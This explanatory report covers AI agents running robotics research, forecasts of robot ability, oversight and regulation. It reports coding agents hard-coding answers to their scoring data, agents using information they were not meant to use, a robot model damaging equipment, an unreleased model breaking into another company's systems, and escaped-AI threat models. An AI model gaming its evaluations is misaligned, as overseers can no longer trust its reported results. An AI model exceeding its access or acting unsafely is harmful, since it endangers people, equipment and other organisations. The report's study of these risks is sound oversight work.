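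A model's performance can improve suddenly even after its release. In RoboARCade, GPT-6 Astra failed one task in all five attempts. It then wrote instructions for itself based on those failures and succeeded in three of five new attempts. After it revised the instructions, it succeeded in all five further attempts. A benchmark score at release may therefore be well below what the same model can do a few days later. The size of this effect is uncertain because the result comes from one task with only five attempts at each stage.

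### Signs that could give warning

The same link between language models and robots could make forecasting easier, because a model's general ability gives some indication of its robot skills before anyone connects it to a robot. In SEAR, success on robot tasks rose steeply with a model's score on a general intelligence index. Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot ratings across 21 language models, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly.

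The indicator failed for some of the models that mattered most. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted.

| Newer model compared with its predecessor | Gain in coding percentile | Gain in robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 317 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 70 points |

A forecast based on coding scores would have predicted the larger gain from Gemini. Adding a measure of general intelligence barely changed the result for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Embodied Agent Arena results also suggest caution about forecasting from perception tests, since Qwen-Max nearly matched Astra on spatial questions but completed less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks.

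Partial progress may be a better early sign of improvement than completed tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's earlier tests on LIBERO, newer models were getting further through tasks even though they completed at most 5.5% of them. Anyone tracking only completed tasks would have seen almost no change. But measuring partial progress would not have helped with GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo, where it scored 1.13 out of 100 even with partial credit.

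Frequent testing can also make advances less surprising. Ilie and colleagues had a record of Claude failing to connect to a robot dog less than a year before a newer version finished five tasks alone. Testing every release would show whether such a change came in one step or several, whereas with only one test a year it looks like a single leap.

### Forecasts made before 2026

Old forecasts about household robots were mostly too optimistic. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects published predictions going back decades. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst wrongly said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 South Korea's information minister wrongly predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

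Rodney Brooks, the iRobot co-founder, made dated forecasts in 2018 about robotics, self-driving cars and other technologies, and has scored them publicly every year. According to *The Overestimate*, a commentary on the eighth review, his forecasts seemed pessimistic at the time but proved too optimistic. The commentary attributes this to the assumption that society will rebuild its infrastructure as fast as the technology improves. This assessment covers all his subjects together, so it is weak evidence about robot skill in particular. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks added new ten-year forecasts, including one on humanoid robots.

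A forecast can also be right about what robots will be able to do but wrong about how much funding they will attract. State of AI's *why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews the publication's own failed prediction about funding for humanoid robots. The publication had not separated whether the robots would work commercially from whether investors would keep funding them. The review recommends that forecasters specify whether they are predicting technical ability, repeated deployment, unit cost or investors' willingness to fund the work.

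That distinction helps explain why straight-line extrapolations of benchmark results were too low while predictions about robots in homes were too high. Someone who responded to the failed predictions about home robots by expecting slow progress everywhere would have badly underestimated benchmark results in 2026.

### Benchmarks, laboratories and workplaces

A jump in one setting may not appear in the others for years.

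| Setting | Measure | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Best policy's odds of success, Yang and colleagues | Doubled about every 2 months from June to October 2026 |
| Physical arms in a laboratory | Best average task score, Leet and colleagues | Doubled about every 54 days from July to October 2026 |
| Workplaces | New physical work that robots become able to do | About 2% of the remaining work each year |

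The simulation forecasts already vary widely. Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best policy is expected to score at least 50% on 90% of its tasks. All the benchmarks except RoboDojo are now saturated, and those that were hard at release took 7 to 21 months. RoboDojo would be saturated in September 2027 if progress continued at its pace since June, but not until 2029 if it slowed to the rate seen on RoboTwin's harder tasks.

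The laboratory trend can't continue in its present form, because one more doubling at the current rate would take the score from 48.4% to almost its maximum in under two months. Success in simulation also didn't guarantee safe behaviour on hardware. Zhang and colleagues halted their physical tests after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment.

Playground's forecast for physical robots depends heavily on the chosen trend. The leading language model now finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark. In a year, the leading model would finish about nine in ten if progress continued at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the slower pace measured over two years.

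Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

Building and installing robots is slow and visible, so outsiders have time to notice a change. A software release could still cause a sudden change among robots already in use, especially if it let them do jobs that used to need custom programming.

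Cost limits that for now. Playground puts the language model's cost at about $115 for each of the hardest tasks completed, and each takes about half an hour. If both keep falling at the pace they have since September, the cost would drop to about $12 and the time to three minutes within a year. Anthropic's 40-year estimate assumes that robot prices will follow past trends, so it would be too long if better software let cheaper robots do the same work.

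## Whether agent-run robotics research is harder to oversee

If robots gain new abilities faster than forecasters expect, people have less time to check each one. How much harder that makes oversight depends on what they are checking. Agents make it harder in some ways for a laboratory manager to stop a dangerous experiment while it runs. They can make it easier for someone reading a paper to check whether the reported success rate is true. They do least to help a regulator find out how widely a new ability has spread and who can use it.

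### The experiment while it runs

A researcher beside a robot can hear a gear grinding or see a cable catch, and can press the emergency stop. When an agent runs experiments overnight, often on several stations at once, nobody is there to do this. Researchers also no longer put the parts back between trials, which used to give them time to think about the last one.

The software can save every command, camera image and line of code, but it doesn't do so automatically. The dashcam project, for example, lacked complete records of the settings for most of its experiments. People also need time to read what the software saves. Karpathy's loop can run about 100 experiments a night, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than eight hours.

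Software can also monitor the agent as it works. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that samples every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, and OpenAI now requires it when training its more capable models with reinforcement learning. The company had not been monitoring an unreleased model that broke into another company's systems during testing, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Forecasts of robot ability have also been too low, so it would be risky to supervise a robotics agent less closely on the assumption that it can't do much.

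Stopping a faulty coding session within half an hour may be soon enough, but a robot arm moving at one metre per second travels 10 cm in a tenth of a second. Physical protection therefore has to work before anyone understands what the agent is doing. ENPIRE's fixed limits on movement and gripper force work this way, and its agents can't edit them. Such limits add almost no delay, unlike the reviewer agent in PyRUA-REAL, but they protect only against hazards that someone anticipated. For example, a force limit that is safe for pushing a pin into a hole won't stop a robot from spilling something hot.

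### Whether the reported result is true

People who run their own trials usually know how they got a result, including which failures they explained away. When an agent runs the trials, they may see only a score and a very long log. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a score can mislead.

Their task came from an app that checks whether people have memorised passages of the Quran. Speech-recognition software turns each recitation into imperfect text. The agents had to write a program that identifies the verses, divides the text between them, and rejects recordings of anything else. The program's score was:

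score = error in identifying verses + error in dividing the text + error in rejecting other recordings

Lower is better, and an empty program that rejects everything scores 2.

The main experiment had 12 runs across two studies. Each study had three runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and three of Codex with GPT-5.5, all with the same instructions and a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. In the first study, the agents could see the recordings used to score them, and reports of failures included the correct verses.

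All six runs arrived at much the same general method. The Claude runs stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when Codex was only modestly ahead. Codex kept going and gained much of its final lead by writing answers to individual recordings into its code, which the instructions did not forbid. Askarbekuly and colleagues counted between 19 and 41 verse numbers in each Codex program and none in Claude's. A few of those numbers may have had a legitimate use, but at least one program matched a garbled transcript to its answer.

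For the second study, the researchers held out 107 of the 258 recordings as a test and told the agents about it. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated each run, because some agents had found information they weren't meant to use. No program in the second study contained memorised answers. The researchers made all these changes at once, so the study can't show which mattered most.

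| Average score (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, on the recordings used for development | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, on the recordings used for development | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out test | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study, held-out test without rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The last two rows differ because of a single mistake. The held-out test had only two recordings that weren't recitations, and one Codex program accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its score. On the other 105 recordings, Codex did better than Claude and varied less. Codex, which had memorised answers in the first study, was therefore also good at writing general code, which surprised the researchers. Its score in the first study couldn't show how much of its success came from memorised answers and how much from general code.

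Three runs per agent on one task are too few to show that one company's agents are more prone to this than another's. The agents also did useful work. Their best program scored 0.079 on the held-out test, compared with 0.760 for the program people had built for the app, which it has since replaced. The researchers chose the winner by its test score, so 0.079 slightly overstates how well it performs. No engineer attempted the task under the same conditions.

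An agent that practises with a robot from the same ten starting positions could memorise them in a similar way, by writing ten sets of coordinates. New starting positions would expose this, but not a bad verifier. The faulty verifier that one SEAR agent passed from session to session would probably have accepted misplaced objects in new scenes too. A separate judge with its own way of measuring the outcome can catch that error, but oversight also needs new starting positions because the judge can't detect memorisation from familiar scenes alone.

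Some of this checking can be easier with agents than with human researchers. Each recitation run saved a version of its code for every experiment, so anyone can trace when a change appeared and count the verse numbers with a script. Few human research projects leave such a detailed history. Both agents also noticed a recording that people had probably labelled wrongly, and a later human review confirmed the mistake.

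Physical results take much longer to check. If a robot fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 100 trials, a tester needs 299 trials in a row without a failure. For a dangerous movement that must happen less than once in 10,000 trials, the tester needs about 30,000. At one trial a minute, the first test takes five hours and the second takes three weeks. If an agent rewrites the robot's program every night, the tester has to start again each time, unless there is good reason to think the changes don't affect safety.

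### How new abilities reach other users

Specialists have often controlled how robot abilities spread. A factory that wanted a robot to do a new job would usually hire an integrator, a company that sets up robots and also has to consider safety guards, robot speeds and where people will stand. In Project Fetch, Claude did part of the technical set-up that once required a specialist's knowledge. Once an agent has written a working program, its owner can copy it to every compatible robot in minutes.

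The owner could send the program's history and tests with it, so that a buyer or regulator could repeat the tests in simulation. But a company may have commercial reasons to keep these records private, in which case outsiders couldn't use them.

### When a robot's code changes after approval

In the European Union, what people call approval is often the manufacturer's own assessment. The manufacturer checks the machine against the safety requirements, declares that it complies and attaches the CE mark. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, covers changes to software as well as to hardware. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

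- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk
- it calls for new guards or protective devices that alter the safety controls, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough

A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including doing a new assessment. If an agent made the change, those duties would fall on the business that used the agent.

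Many overnight revisions wouldn't meet these conditions. A program that grips the same box better, at the same speed and within the same limits, creates no new hazard. A riskier program might also fall outside the definition if it didn't require the kinds of protection listed. Other laws would still require the employer to keep workers safe.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, treats safety functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed and reach, separately from the program that does the job. But it also calls for a risk assessment of the whole application, including the tool, the task and the surroundings. If a new program changes any of these significantly, someone has to revisit the assessment. For example, an arm that throws an object, as GPT-6 Astra's did, can stay inside its permitted space while the object flies out of it.

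The standard is voluntary, though companies commonly use such standards to show they meet legal requirements. In the United States, where many of the experiments above took place, the federal workplace-safety agency has no standard specifically for robots and relies on more general rules.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI in machinery as high-risk if the AI is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and if EU machinery law requires an outside body to assess it. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A vision network that slows a robot arm when a person comes near could meet these conditions, although it's less clear whether a network that has stopped learning counts as self-evolving. A vision-language-action model that only decides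 how to fold a towel would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

High-risk systems need a new assessment after a substantial modification, which here means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't require another one. These duties were due to start for machinery in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

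Both laws therefore give manufacturers a reason to plan for changes in advance. A manufacturer could assess a range of possible programs, set limits on speed, force and space, and let an agent revise the code within those limits. This would resemble ENPIRE's arrangement, but the manufacturer would have to show that the limits were safe for every program the agent might write, which is much harder than testing one program.

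The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, and its AI Act excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research. A standard industrial arm doesn't become exempt just because a laboratory buys it. But these rules apply mainly when someone sells a machine or puts it into service, so an agent's experiments may be over before the rules apply.

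### Whether company safety frameworks count robotics

The leading AI companies also set rules for their own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for "AI self-improvement", High and Critical. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

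A High rating requires stronger security controls. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model rated High in this category that OpenAI has released outside the company.

Progress in robotics would not by itself move a model towards either threshold, because both concern AI research, mostly at OpenAI. A model that writes good training code for robots can probably write it for language models too, so the framework may well cover the agent, but it doesn't cover the robot abilities that the agent produces. The framework's other main categories are cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks. It comes closest to covering robots at the Critical biological level, which a model can reach if people can connect it to equipment that makes a dangerous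 biological agent without human help.

OpenAI could add a category for physical ability only if it met five criteria. One is a plausible route to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another is that the ability can be measured. A better towel-folding policy fails the severe-harm criterion. A general ability to operate any machine might meet it, but would be hard to measure while simulation scores poorly predict how robots perform in real workplaces.

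The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European rules, doesn't list robotics as a risk either. Its four risk tiers cover cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its thresholds may change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* comes closer to covering robotics. In version 3, Anthropic warned that AI could automate research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, and gave robotics as an example. But it expressed the threshold for AI research in terms of doubling the rate of AI progress. It clarified that definition in April without significantly changing it, and version 3.4 (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic therefore still measures the wider danger through progress in AI.

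Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The September 2025 version set two critical levels for machine-learning research. The first was a substantial acceleration of AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second was a model that could fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Google's robot-learning researchers might count as such a team, but a robot's new skill would not by itself reach either level. In the same update, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company, which matters because research agents can do a lot of work before the model is released to the public.

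The companies also largely judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, criticises the framework's limited external accountability. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 safety report. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Those evaluations should help, but deciding whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold is a separate task.

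### Whether physical ability could spread before safeguards

The argument for catastrophic risk is that capable robots would weaken a protection that exists today. People who misuse an AI system, or a system that has escaped control, still need human help for most physical work, and the helpers may refuse, make mistakes or alert someone. If research agents quickly produced the skills robots need for this work, companies and individuals could copy those skills to existing robots before anyone had agreed on suitable safeguards.

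Safety rules change slowly. ISO 10218 went 14 years between its 2011 and 2025 editions, and the EU's current machinery directive will be more than 20 years old when its replacement takes effect. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the same worry about AI research in general, that it could move faster than people can respond. OpenAI warned in its 2023 framework that a burst of progress could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that society most needs to go slowly when the most extreme risks are emerging, which is when automated research could speed up progress.

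The main reply is that robots are physical objects that someone has to build, deliver, power and repair, and that governments can count. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, estimated that about 4.7 million industrial robots were at work in 2024, including about 540,000 installed that year. Most are fixed in place in factories and already come under workplace-safety rules, and new software can't give them legs or better hands.

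The need for real-world data may also slow progress. Transformer reports this argument from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Davidson's response that AI laboratories produce much of the data they need to automate their own research. That response is much weaker for robotics, which still depends on physical trials.

Together, these points make it unlikely that millions of capable new robots could appear without warning. They are less reassuring about robots already in use, because new software can change what those robots do without changing their number. The agent-developed updates at Ambi Robotics brought only small gains, but a much larger improvement could be deployed the same way. Official counts also miss many small machines, such as RoboBuilder's toy-brick robots. Such robots are too weak to do much harm, but an attacker might need only one suitable machine.

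Machine-safety assessments under existing regulation cover the risk that a robot will injure someone during normal use or foreseeable misuse. They aren't designed to evaluate what a hostile group could do with thousands of robots, or whether one stolen password would let it control them all. The EU's new cybersecurity requirements for machinery partly address this gap by requiring protection against tampering with safety-critical software.

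Counting robots would be more useful for oversight if regulators also knew what software the robots ran and who could update it. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of the safety software uploaded to a machine after its sale, and each entry must stay available for five years. It doesn't require the same record for the ordinary program that determines what job the robot can do, which research agents are most likely to change.
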